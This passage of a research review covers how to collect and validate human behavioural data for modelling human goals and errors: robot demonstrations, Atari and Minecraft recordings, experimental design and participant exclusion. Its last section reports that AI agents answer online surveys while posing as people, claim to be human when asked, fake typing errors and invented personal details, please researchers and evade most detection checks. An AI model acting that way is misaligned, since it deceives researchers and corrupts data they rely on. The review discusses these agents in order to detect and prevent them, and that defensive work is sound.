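*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies variety in tasks, robot bodies and demonstrators. It uses AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations of 217 everyday tasks, all recorded on one type of robot.

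To compare tasks, the researchers trained three programs, each on a different sample of the same size. They then gave all three the same further training on four test tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich.

| Sample used for the first stage of training | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations from a tenth of the places | 0.33 |
| All demonstrations of the tenth of tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
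| A tenth of the demonstrations of every task | 0.46 |

The third sample worked best even though fewer of its demonstrations contained the skills needed for the test (59%, compared with 71% in the second sample). Variety in places mattered more than variety in skills when the researchers changed the objects or surroundings. In those tests, the sample with few places scored 0.13 below the most varied one, while the sample with few tasks scored 0.08 or 0.09 below it.

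Adding demonstrations without adding variety had a smaller effect. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 100,000 to a million with the same variety of tasks, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.42. Ten times as many environments would remove about three quarters of the shortfall, according to Lin and colleagues' formulas. The two studies' tasks and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results of both support adding variety.

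Variety in robot bodies was less important. The researchers compared a program trained on AgiBot's robot with one trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection that covers 22 kinds of robot. They then trained both to control an arm that appeared only in Open X-Embodiment. With 125 demonstrations per task on that arm, the Open X-Embodiment program did slightly better. With 250 the two were equal, and with more the AgiBot program did better. This shows that a program can adapt to a new body without having learned from many bodies, but not that variety in bodies is useless, because the two collections also differ in quality and consistency.

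The most disputed result concerns demonstrators, who differ in the path they take and in how fast they move along it. The programs in this study predict a fixed number of movements at a time. Suppose two people carry a slice of bread along the same path, one three times as fast as the other. From the same starting image, the program has to learn to cover a third of the path from the slow recording and the whole path from the fast one. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the usual speed for each camera image, then stretched or compressed the recordings to match. They left differences in path alone, because reaching an object from the left and reaching it from the right can both be good strategies.

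Evening out the speeds in both stages of training raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as using 2.5 times as many demonstrations in the first stage. The researchers conclude that variety among demonstrators can confuse learning. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that variation in speed confuses learning, and one person's speed also varies between attempts. They did not compare recordings from a few people with recordings from many. A direct test would compare one expert with several equally skilled ones, using the same total number of demonstrations. Evening out speeds would also not work for robot tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

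Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, object to the usual practice of discarding weak demonstrations because it also discards the unusual situations they contain. They propose giving these demonstrations less weight instead. They have no results yet, and their company is developing a robot for collecting data from a wide range of contributors, so their proposal is not evidence against Shi and colleagues.

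### A skilled robot or a model of people

Whether differences between people are a nuisance may depend on what the data are for. A robot developer wants a policy that succeeds, while someone modelling people wants to know the planner D, including its flaws and how it varies from person to person. If one operator pauses for a second before pouring and another does not, the first may be more afraid of spilling, or may find it hard to judge distances through a camera. Removing the pause makes the data more consistent but also removes evidence about what the operator cares about or finds difficult.

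If this explanation is right, leaving out weak demonstrators should make a robot more successful but make the model worse at predicting what a new group of people will do. None of these robot studies measured both effects. Researchers could start testing this with the robomimic recordings, because they come with the operators' skill levels.

The program that best predicts human demonstrations is not always the most successful at the task. When Mandlekar and colleagues picked the version of a program that best predicted held-out demonstrations, its success rate was 10% to 100% lower than that of the best version. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of training the vision network and found that the one that gave more accurate predictions of human movements (a squared error of 0.0049 instead of 0.006) gave the robot a lower score (0.72 instead of 0.90). A developer who wants a skilled robot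 should therefore not select it by how well it predicts people. But neither result shows that including more kinds of people would improve the predictions. The chess program Maia is more relevant to that question, since it learns weak players' habits from weak players' games.

Even if the explanation is right, large robot collections are a poor source of examples of human error. Lin and colleagues advise collectors to standardise how they move and how long they take, and AgiBot World relies on skilled operators and strict checks. Some of the remaining mistakes, such as missed grasps, may come from awkward remote controls rather than from how people normally plan. Staged failures are not a substitute for real mistakes. For one robomimic data set, an operator put a can in the right bin 100 times and deliberately threw it outside 100 times, so the throws show a person competently pursuing a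 different goal.

### Games that wait for the player

Video games are a more natural place to look for mistakes, unless the researchers prevent them. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) recorded four people playing 20 Atari games for a total of 117 hours. The data include almost eight million actions and where the players were looking. These games normally run at 60 frames per second, but in this study they paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at 20 frames per second if the player held the key down.

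The pauses greatly reduce errors caused by reaction delay and by failing to notice something. People take about a quarter of a second to react, so at full speed each recorded action responds to an earlier screen. In one example from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to catch a ball, the right move came 17 frames too late. In Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one player was watching a red car and didn't notice the pink one that hit the chicken.

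With the pauses, players averaged 440 points in Breakout, compared with about 31 in two earlier studies at full speed. Their best scores were close to or above the world record in eight of the 20 games. Zhang and colleagues designed the pauses to produce nearly optimal decisions, but the earlier studies had different players, so the pauses may not explain the whole difference in scores.

Data from paused games are good for teaching a program to play well, and programs that copied them scored higher than similar programs trained on earlier collections. One of those earlier collections, the Atari Grand Challenge, came from online players of very different skill levels, so it may be the better source for a model of human error. Using a β estimated from the paused games would greatly overestimate how reliably people play at full speed, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating reliability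 does more harm than underestimating it. Recording the same people with and without pauses would show which mistakes come from time pressure.

Even in the paused games, where players look and how long they take to act show something about how they decide. In the game Frostbite, a player looked at one spot and acted after 217 milliseconds in a simple situation, but looked at several places and took 1,158 milliseconds in a more complicated one. Evening out the timing, as Shi and colleagues did for robots, would remove this clue to how hard the player found each decision.

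Eye movements can also help separate goals from mistakes. In the Freeway accident, the eye-tracking data suggest that the player had not noticed the pink car. Without eye tracking, an observer might conclude that the player did not mind being hit by pink cars. When the researchers gave a copying program a model of where players look, the program predicted actions better in every game, and its game scores rose by an average of 115%. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) uses the same recordings to study how players' decisions depend on what they look at directly, what they see at the edge of their vision and what happened earlier.

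The recordings cover four players and 20 games, so they also show at least some of the same people in more than one game, which Psych-201 does not do. But four players are far too few to show how people in general differ. All four were familiar with the games, so the recordings leave out beginners' mistakes.

### Minecraft tasks without a score

Atari games are less useful for testing whether a program can infer a goal, because their rules reveal so much of it. In some of them, any play other than the intended kind soon ends the game, so even programs driven only by curiosity do well. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) make this point in *BEDD*, which presents data from BASALT, a competition with four tasks that are hard to specify. The tasks take place in Minecraft, where players explore and build in a world made of blocks, and none has a programmed score.

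| Task | Hours recorded | Average length | Counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 91 | 1 minute | 93% |
| Make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 97 | 1.4 minutes | 98% |
| Build a pen next to a village house and put two animals of the same kind in it | 89 | 2 minutes | 95% |
| Build a house in the style of the village without harming the village | 85 | 6.5 minutes | 92% |

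Twenty paid contractors and three members of the BASALT team made the recordings. The instructions left some decisions to them, such as what makes a waterfall beautiful, so their behaviour partly reflects their own tastes. This makes the data more useful for studying preferences than recordings of people fitting a nut over a rod.

The figures in the last column are a poor measure of how well people did, because an attempt counts as a success if the player chose to end it and as a failure if the player died or ran out of time. One player ended the search for a cave after less than two seconds, probably by pressing the wrong key, and the attempt counted as a success. Other players finished their waterfalls but kept looking at them until time ran out, so their attempts counted as failures.

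In 67 recordings, the player found a cave but kept exploring and looked for others. These recordings all have the same label in their file names, so they probably come from one contractor who misunderstood the instructions. If so, all 67 reflect the same misunderstanding. Alternatively, the contractor may have known what to do and simply enjoyed exploring. An observer cannot tell from the recordings whether the player had a different goal, made a mistake or understood the task differently.

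Milani and colleagues recommend that users remove such episodes or check them carefully, which is sensible when training a program to find caves. But for modelling people, the 67 recordings are among the most interesting in the collection, and the contractor might have explained them if asked a short question.

The data set also contains 3,049 comparisons in which 65 other people watched videos of two players, chose the better one and explained why. They answered questions about separate parts of each task, which showed, for example, that one program made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. But these judges saw only computer programs and two human experts, and nobody rated the contractors' demonstrations in the same way. Rating them this way would measure human error without relying on a programmed score. Alternatively, researchers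 could use a task that has a score but hide the score from the program that must infer the goal.

Even with better labels, the recordings would include few people who were new to Minecraft. The job advertisement did not require experience with the game, but the contractors who lacked it did not continue. As with the robots and the Atari games, the people most likely to make mistakes are largely missing from the data.

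## How to lay out a data set that can test a model

Some people in the Atari recordings play more than one game, but there are only four players. Psych-201 has over 200,000 people, but none of them appears in more than one experiment. To learn how errors vary both between people and between tasks, researchers have to decide which people will do which tasks before they record anything.

### Nested and crossed designs

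In a nested design, each person does only one task, while in a crossed design, every person does every task. Suppose researchers use a nested design to study how much people underestimate the time small jobs will take. Ana and Ben underestimate the time they need to fold their laundry by 2 and 4 minutes. Carla and Dev underestimate the time they need to answer their emails by 9 and 11 minutes. The errors may differ because people underestimate emails more than laundry, or because Carla and Dev are more optimistic than Ana and Ben.

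Randomly assigning a thousand people to each job would answer that question, because the two groups would be alike on average. But it would not show whether Ben is more optimistic than Ana in general or only about laundry, because the data would include no other forecasts from Ben. Suppose Ana and Ben now forecast both jobs.

| Possible result | Ana, laundry | Ben, laundry | Ana, emails | Ben, emails |
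|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is more optimistic about both jobs | 2 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Ben is more optimistic about laundry, Ana about emails | 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Statisticians call the pattern in the bottom row an interaction between person and task. A program can learn how optimistic Ben is from one job and correct his forecasts for another if most people resemble the top row, but not if most resemble the bottom row.

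People get tired, and what they learn in one task may change how they do the next, so nobody can do every task. Putting the tasks in a random order for each person spreads these effects evenly across the tasks. Researchers can also give each person only some of the tasks. If 190 people each do five of 20 tasks, chosen at random, any two tasks will have about ten people in common.

### Sampling situations as well as people

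In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that sampling situations properly might matter more than sampling people properly, because people are probably more alike than situations are. *Representative design* (Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) explains the method he proposed. Researchers first define the set of situations they want to draw conclusions about, then sample from it or construct situations that resemble it. Brunswik distrusted experiments that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, because they can separate things that go together in life. For example, long jobs are often also unfamiliar. People may therefore forecast long but familiar jobs in a laboratory differently from the long jobs they face at home.

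Lee Cronbach and colleagues later turned the concern about situations into arithmetic. Their generalizability theory, set out in a 1972 book, treats each measurement as a sum of contributions from the person, the task, the interaction between them and chance. If n people each do m tasks, with k trials per task, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(person)/n + σ²(task)/m + σ²(person×task)/(nm) + σ²(trial)/(nmk)

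Each σ² is the variance that one source adds to the measurements. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average in the data is likely to be from the average over all the people and tasks of interest.

Suppose the variances, in the order of the formula, are 4, 4, 8 and 16 squared minutes. The researchers can collect 10,000 forecasts in total, and they collect ten from each person for each job.

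| Tasks | People | Standard error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.67 |

With a single task, almost all the uncertainty comes from the term σ²(task)/m, which stays at 4 however many people take part. Collecting ten times as many forecasts from each of the 1,000 people would leave the standard error at 2.00. A data set can also have too many tasks. With 100 tasks, the researchers can include only ten people, and the differences between people start to account for most of the uncertainty.

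Researchers who study one task cannot estimate how much tasks vary, so they usually leave that term out. In this example they would report a standard error of 0.12 minutes, which is right for laundry, but the standard error for small jobs in general is about 17 times as large. In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni argues that psychologists routinely do this. They treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend their conclusions to apply beyond the ones they studied. Ignoring this variation can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

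By the same formula, a nested design can estimate an average more precisely than a crossed one. Suppose the researchers spread 1,000 different people over the 20 jobs, with 50 people in each job and ten forecasts per person. The number of forecasts is the same, but the standard error falls to 0.46, because 1,000 people represent humanity better than 50 do. The nested design is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants an average, if recruiting people is cheap.

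The crossed design is better for modelling individuals. Within any one job, the variance between people is 4 + 8 = 12, and the nested data give only this total. The crossed data also show that 4 of the 12, or a third, comes from differences between people that carry over to other jobs. In Eckstein and colleagues' three learning games, the links between games were even weaker.

### Mapping the possible experiments

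The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, which is rarely true. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more systematic way to choose them, called integrative experiment design. Researchers list every feature that might affect the result, such as the size of a group or the time allowed. Each possible experiment is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The researchers run a sample of these experiments and build a model that has to predict the results of the others. They can't run every experiment, because even 20 yes-or-no features allow more than a million.

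Almaatouq and colleagues describe a step toward this in research on subliminal cues. An earlier experiment had found that cues people could not consciously see still affected whether they favoured speed or accuracy. Another group then ran nearly 5,000 tiny experiments, randomly varying 16 features such as the cue's colour. The cues had an effect only when people could see them.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) is the first demonstration of integrative experiment design. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared fund, which grows and is then divided equally. The researchers asked whether groups end up richer if players can pay to fine each other. They varied 14 features across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants.

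To train their model, they ran 320 conditions once each, because many different conditions reveal interactions between features better than repeats of a few. To test it, they randomly chose 20 new pairs of conditions, each with one condition that allowed fines and one that didn't, and ran 8 to 12 games in each condition to measure the results precisely. Depending on the condition, fines lowered a group's earnings by up to 44% or raised them by up to 43%, on a scale adjusted for the stakes.

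The model had to predict how efficient each new group would be with fines, given the rules and the result without fines. It explained 53% of the variation, measured against always guessing the average from the training games. The averaged forecasts of 53 academics explained 2% and those of 500 laypeople 5%, and no individual forecaster beat the model. But there were only 20 test experiments, and the 95% interval for the model's advantage over the academics just includes zero, so a different 20 might have shown a smaller advantage.

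Almaatouq and colleagues' proposal drew dozens of published replies. In one, Holleman and colleagues object that many points in such a space are situations people rarely or never meet, and note that nobody has checked whether the gambles in choices13k resemble the risks people actually take. Almaatouq and colleagues answer that researchers who want conclusions about ordinary life can sample from it, but that conditions that are unusual today may become common later.

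Goal inference needs both unusual situations and a representative sample. Unusual environments are valuable for learning a person's goal. For example, how somebody reacts to a faulty lift can show whether they want to be on the top floor or like pressing the button. But to estimate how often a finished model will be wrong in use, its developers need to test it on situations in the proportions that users will meet them.

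In another reply, Eugene Vaynberg and three other philosophers point out that two experiments can use the same word for different things. If one laboratory calls operators "experienced" after ten hours of practice and another does so after they pass a test, placing both groups at the same point on a scale of experience would be misleading. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that defining the dimensions is an unsolved problem, though one that affects all experiments.

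*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) had already raised a more basic objection in response to Yarkoni. It argued that people's behaviour changes with what they know, so generalisation has to come from theories of how people represent their surroundings, not from observing the same effect in many settings. Andrews and colleagues' work on lotteries partly supports this, because economic theories predicted answers to new lotteries better than flexible learning methods did, but the researchers needed a variety of lotteries to find that out.

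### Five tests, from easy to hard

Once people and tasks are crossed, researchers can test a model by holding back all the data from some people and some tasks. Every such test is vulnerable to data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model before the test. The tests below are in their usual order of difficulty.

| New to the model | What passing supports | How leakage can fake a pass |
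|---|---|---|
| Trials | Predicting more choices by the same people in the same tasks | The model has seen the same person's choices just before and after the missing one |
| People | Using the model on similar people in the same tasks | Somebody took part twice under different names |
| Environments | Using it in other settings of a familiar task | The "new" setting is nearly a copy of an old one |
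| Tasks | Using what it learned about these people when they do other, similar tasks | The training text included published results for the task |
| People and tasks together | Using it on similar people and tasks that supplied no data | Any of the above, or a developer who kept adjusting the model until it passed |

Suppose 50 people each do 20 tasks, giving 1,000 combinations of person and task. If researchers train a model on 40 people and 16 tasks, they use 640 combinations. Another 160 test the model on new people in familiar tasks, 160 on familiar people in new tasks, and 40 on new people in new tasks. Four new tasks are too few for a precise result, so researchers can repeat the procedure, holding back a different four each time. They still need a final set of tasks, which they can either leave unused until they have finished adjusting the model or collect afterwards.

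In a nested data set such as Psych-201, a new experiment always has new people too, so nobody can use it to test a model on familiar people in new tasks. If a model does badly on a new experiment, the tasks or the people could be the reason.

The choice of test can change which model looks best. A developer who tested Oh and Gobet's models only on new people would have seen little reason to use a larger one, because size mattered mainly in unseen experiments. Oh and Gobet trust their models' estimates of how predictable people are for the kinds of experiment in the training data, but consider them unvalidated for other kinds.

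The order in the table is a rule of thumb, because a badly designed new environment can confuse people more than a new task does. The order also doesn't set how well a model has to do to pass. At a minimum, the model should beat a simple rule that uses the same information, such as predicting that people will repeat their last choice.

### What counts as the right answer

A model of people can also fail an otherwise fair test because the official answers are wrong about people. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 240 people 300 questions from ten well-known AI benchmarks, each with a single official answer. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer, but on 80 questions fewer than half did. One benchmark labels the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive,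 but most participants thought it was more supportive than not.

This study is nested, because each participant saw questions from only one benchmark. Random assignment makes the comparison between benchmarks fair, but the results cannot show whether some people disagree with official answers on every benchmark.

Ying and colleagues make five recommendations. Developers should collect answers from enough real people and compare a model with the full spread of those answers, instead of the majority's choice. They should also record how sure each person is. In the study, 58% of ratings fell between 20 and 80 on a scale from 1 to 100, which a yes-or-no question would have hidden. Such ratings could also distinguish a person's doubt from disagreement between people, which data sets like choices13k cannot do.

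The other two recommendations concern the choice of tasks. Developers should start from a theory of the ability they want to measure. A review found 220 tasks and measures of how people understand what others think and feel, yet many AI benchmarks use only one kind, in which a character has a false belief about where an object is. The tasks should also be as rich and ambiguous as everyday situations.

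Ying and colleagues also suggest publishing answers free of human bias alongside the human answers, where possible. Researchers studying human error need both, because the difference between them is the error a model has to explain.

### Hiding the score from the program

A model can predict people well with the wrong reward function, so accurate predictions are not enough to test an inferred goal. Experimenters can instead give people a goal, such as a score in a game, and hide the score from the program that infers their goal. They then let the program act on the goal it inferred and count the points it earns.

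In an exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, one commenter described the simplest acceptable benchmark of this kind. People who have never played a video game try to get the highest score they can, but clearly play badly. The program receives everything they saw and did, but not their scores. It then plays in their place and must earn as many points as possible, still without seeing the score. Everyone who tests a program uses the same published rules.

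The players have to be beginners, so that a program can't score well just by copying them. A program that scores much higher than copying would allow must have identified the goal some other way. With expert players, copying alone could produce a high score, so the score wouldn't show whether the program had identified the goal.

A program's idea of what players are trying to do could come from the game instead of the players, since many games are built so that any sensible play earns points. To prevent this, experimenters could use several scoring rules in the same game. Some players might earn points for collecting red objects and others for avoiding them, and the program would have to infer from their play which rule applied.

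The commenter also described a harder version, in which the program has to help another player. The benchmark includes a second program that imitates a human player very well. The program under test joins the game with its own view and controls, and has to raise the simulated player's score without being given any recordings or seeing any points. This is closer to what people want from an assistant, which usually has to work out their goals while they are still pursuing them.

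Another participant replied that suitable recordings of people already existed in two Atari data sets, Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay, and that many papers had run similar tests with programs as the demonstrators. In this participant's view, few researchers were working on the problem because few were interested in learning values from demonstrations. Most had moved on to comparisons and feedback in words, and from video games to language models.

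The reply is right that researchers could start without new recordings, but Atari-HEAD does not meet the commenter's conditions, because its players knew the games and played them extremely well.

### Small tasks that find specific faults

A low score in a full video game does not show what went wrong. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of tiny tasks meant to make faults easier to find. Each task is as simple as possible and tests one ability or one known flaw. Together, the tasks cover a wide range of problems.

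In one task, a program can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route of two steps. It can also try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise loses 100. An early form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators follow each path with a probability proportional to exp(total reward), as if they could control whether the shortcut works. That method did badly on this task, while a later version that accounts for chance did well.

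In another task, the program can continue or stop early, and each step earns a point in one version and loses a point in the other. Two implementations of the same imitation method matched the expert when steps earned points and did worse than random behaviour when steps lost points. A third did the opposite. Each had a built-in bias toward long or short episodes, which looked like skill in the version where that bias raised the score.

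Two more tasks show that learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons fail in different situations. In the first, the expert always turns right at a fork, but the program starts on the left branch, where the expert never went. Methods that learned from demonstrations had no data on which way to go from there, and some did worse than random because they kept turning right. A method that learned from comparisons of the program's own attempts solved the task easily. In the second task, the only reward came after ten correct choices in a row. The comparison method struggled because it rarely found the reward by itself, whereas demonstrations showed the other methods how to reach it.

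Freire and colleagues' demonstrators were programs that behave optimally, so their tasks cannot test whether a method handles human error. Researchers could replace these experts with simulated people who have a known bias, such as Chan and colleagues' optimists or short-sighted planners. If a method wrongly interprets an optimist's behaviour in a world with four states, it is unlikely to do better with real people in Minecraft.

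### When the assigned score is not the real goal

The main weakness of a hidden-score test is that the experimenters know which score people were told to maximise, but not what they wanted. Alsobay and colleagues paid players according to their own earnings. Players got back at most 0.7 units for each unit they put into the fund, so in any single round they earned most by contributing nothing. Yet in the training games without fines, they contributed 73% of what they had.

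Some players may have hoped to encourage others to contribute in later rounds. Some may have cared about the group, and some may have misunderstood the rules. A benchmark that treated each player's earnings as the true goal would penalise a program for correctly inferring that a player was generous.

People pursuing their own goals may behave differently in other ways too. They can change their minds halfway, and may take more care over something that matters to them than over points in a game. Almaatouq, one of Alsobay's co-authors, sees "a large gap" between such simplified games and real settings like vaccination. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), he advises policymakers to run the same kind of experiment in the setting they care about. A developer can test predictions this way but can't run a hidden-score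 test, because there is no score to hide when people choose their own goals.

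## Collecting the data and checking that they are sound

Even a well-planned grid of people and tasks is of little use if some participants drop out, click at random or let a chatbot answer for them. Researchers screen for these problems, but screening can also remove the human errors that the data set was meant to record.

### Who takes part and who stays in

Many researchers recruit through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and discard much of the data they collect. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), an experiment on which jobs people would hand to an AI, researchers kept the choices of 200 people. They excluded another 107 who failed the quality checks and 17 who tried to take part more than once.

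Other participants choose to drop out. In *Probing sustained attention and fatigue across the lifespan*, 16 people (11.4%) quit before the end, and the researchers replaced them. If those who quit were the ones who tired fastest, the final sample understates how tiring the task was. *Using mixture modeling to examine differences in perceptual decision-making* reports that MTurk workers dropped out more often than local students and residents, and analyses only those who finished. Differences between the groups may therefore partly reflect who was willing to stay.

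Excluding people for making errors is the most damaging step when the data are meant for a model of human error. Suppose half the participants pick the better of two options 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, or 75% overall. If the options differ in value by 1, noisy rationality gives β = ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. If a researcher excludes everyone below 70%, only the more accurate half remains and the estimate of β doubles to 2.2, and overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it.

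Such exclusions are common and often sensible for the question being studied. *Judging the difficulty of perceptual decisions* excluded 21 people from its second session because their judgements of difficulty were too inaccurate. One study in *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* dropped 46 of 301 people because their acceptance rates were above 90%. Somebody who almost always accepts may be pressing one key without looking, or may be unusually generous.

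Even checks unrelated to the task can distort a sample. In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) use real data to illustrate how removing people who fail attention checks can skew the psychological traits of the remaining sample. They also describe an earlier study of conscientiousness from their laboratory, in which participants had to commit to about two hours of surveys and games, follow detailed instructions and pass several checks. As a result, people low in conscientiousness were the least likely to reach the final analysis.

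Careless answers can create false correlations as well as add noise, so keeping every participant is not a solution. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* explains how this happens. Suppose most people score about 3 on an anxiety scale from 0 to 20. Someone who ticks boxes at random scores about 10, and probably also does badly on a memory test in the same session. A few such people can make anxiety seem correlated with poor memory even if the two are unrelated, and recruiting more participants does not remove the effect.

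Researchers can reduce both problems by excluding people only on evidence that is separate from the behaviour under study. They can also publish the excluded records with the reason for each exclusion, so that others can repeat the analysis with and without those records.

### When poor data look like poor judgement

Someone paid a flat £1 for a ten-minute task doubles their hourly pay by finishing in five minutes, so hasty choices that look like errors may serve their own goal. A bonus for good answers makes people more careful, but it also gives them a goal set by the experimenter.

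An automatic rule can detect when people have stopped taking part, regardless of how well they choose. The learning task in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* ended early if a person made no valid choice in five trials in a row, or in more than 5% of all trials, so a person who made poor but valid choices could continue.

Practice and fatigue are harder to spot because they can cancel out. If practice cuts a person's error rate by eight percentage points over an hour and fatigue adds eight, the recorded error rate stays the same. A rest break helps to separate them, since people recover from fatigue but keep most of what they have learned. Some participants also arrive well practised. *Public opinion trends in American society* raises the concern that people who take many surveys may differ from those who take few.

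A clumsy interface can also make a capable participant look incompetent. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents completed ten behavioural experiments in a web browser. In one, dots drift across the screen, and people judge their direction faster when more of the dots move together. This pattern appeared in none of the 21 agent sessions that could have shown it, but the agents saw the screen as still pictures, and no single picture could show the dots moving.

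Fernandez and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an expected pattern may be missing. The participant may not behave that way, the session may have ended too early to tell, or the participant may never have received the necessary information. The same distinction is useful when participants use small phone screens or awkward robot controls, because the interface may cause some of their errors. Researchers can measure what share of the errors it causes by adding trials that require no judgement, such as "click the red circle".

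### Repeating trials to separate slips from biases

A person who gets 30% of choices wrong may be careless, biased or both. Researchers can better distinguish these causes by presenting every problem twice, far enough apart that people have forgotten their first answer. The problems need a known right answer, as when one gamble dominates the other.

Suppose three people each answer 100 problems twice, and each gets 30% of the 200 answers wrong.

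| | Slips only | Fixed bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems wrong both times | 9 | 30 | 21 |
| Problems wrong once | 42 | 0 | 18 |
| Problems right both times | 49 | 70 | 61 |

The first person slips at random 30% of the time, so they slip twice on the same problem in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of cases. The second person never slips but always gets the same 30 problems wrong.

For the third person, let e be the chance of a slip and b the share of problems in which a bias makes them favour the wrong answer. Their two answers to a problem differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so

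2e(1 − e) = 0.18, which gives e = 0.10

The overall error rate then gives b:

b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e = 0.30, which gives b = 0.25

This person slips only 10% of the time but is biased in a quarter of the problems. An observer who treated all the errors as noise would think the person three times as careless as they are and learn nothing about the bias.

The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely in every problem. If a person guessed in half the problems and slipped 10% of the time in the rest, they would get 13 problems wrong twice without any bias. More repetitions can distinguish bias from noise, because a noisily rational person is never more likely to choose the worse option than the better one. Someone who is only guessing has about a 1% chance of getting a problem wrong in at least nine of ten attempts, so that result points to a bias. But people who remember their first answer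 may repeat it for consistency, which makes a single slip look like a bias.

### Answers written by language models

All these checks assume that a person gave the answers, but workers may have used a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) used keystroke records and a trained classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers did so when asked to summarise a text. Xu and Malkin (2026) cite that estimate in *A Penny for Your Prompts* and add their own, from a survey about drones they ran in the summer of 2025.

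Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers online surveys without a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It kept track of its invented age, income and education, and typed its answers one key at a time, with typing errors. When instructed to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. It could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

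Later studies measured how often this kind of thing happens.

- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that the platform Prolific funded, using its own detection tool.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven platforms, and also gave their survey to 211 people in person.

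| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who probably used a language model for a written answer | over 80% | under 10% (Prolific) |
| Prolific-funded study | Responses with text that a person probably did not write | about 16% | under 1% (12 companies together) |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |

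The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Xu and Malkin counted people who had help with their writing and found nobody who had handed the whole survey to an agent. Zhang and colleagues found that 2.4% of the people they tested in person also failed, so Prolific's 6% is hard to distinguish from false alarms. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the Prolific study because the company has not released its detection tool. But all three studies found MTurk much worse than the alternatives. This does not cast doubt on choices13k, which was collected on MTurk before modern chatbots existed.

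The in-person group was useful for finding bad tests. More than 16% of real people failed some of the 12 tests that Zhang and colleagues tried, and without that group for comparison, a researcher would have mistaken those people for machines. The best single test checked for typing that was too fast or too even, or for unusual patterns of pasting. Other tests used questions that are easy only for a machine, or instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

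Undetected agents can change a study's conclusions. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed the suspected agents, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer reliably different from the in-person average.

Researchers disagree about whether cost protects online studies. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that passed the ones it attempted, but it cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran free models on their own computer, paying only for hardware and electricity. These agents finished a survey in about five to ten minutes and passed most checks, but they followed one type of hidden instruction every time. The two results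 are compatible because evading every test costs much more than evading most of them. Researchers who always use the same published tests lose the protection that this extra cost provides.

No single check detected all nine of Rilla and colleagues' AI agents, but written answers distinguished them from people better than timing or ratings did. Preventing AI use is less reliable than detecting it. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 people on Prolific whom they had asked not to use it, but disabling copy and paste on MTurk led to worse answers.

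Tasks that people perform on a screen are harder to fake than surveys, for now. In only 167 of 400 sessions did Fernandez and colleagues' agents pass every check for completing an experiment properly, and they took up to ten times as long as people to respond. These were mostly cheap models, though, and Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, already suspect machines in a reaction-time experiment with 39 participants. They propose three checks:

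- Human reaction times have a long tail of slow responses.
- They vary more in conditions where people are slower on average.
- Each one tends to resemble those just before it.

Several participants' data lacked some of these features. Nobody confirmed that these participants were machines, and with three checks on 39 people, a few odd results could be due to chance. Still, the checks need only the time of each response, but they cannot be run on a data set that stores choices without times.

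### Putting many experiments into one format

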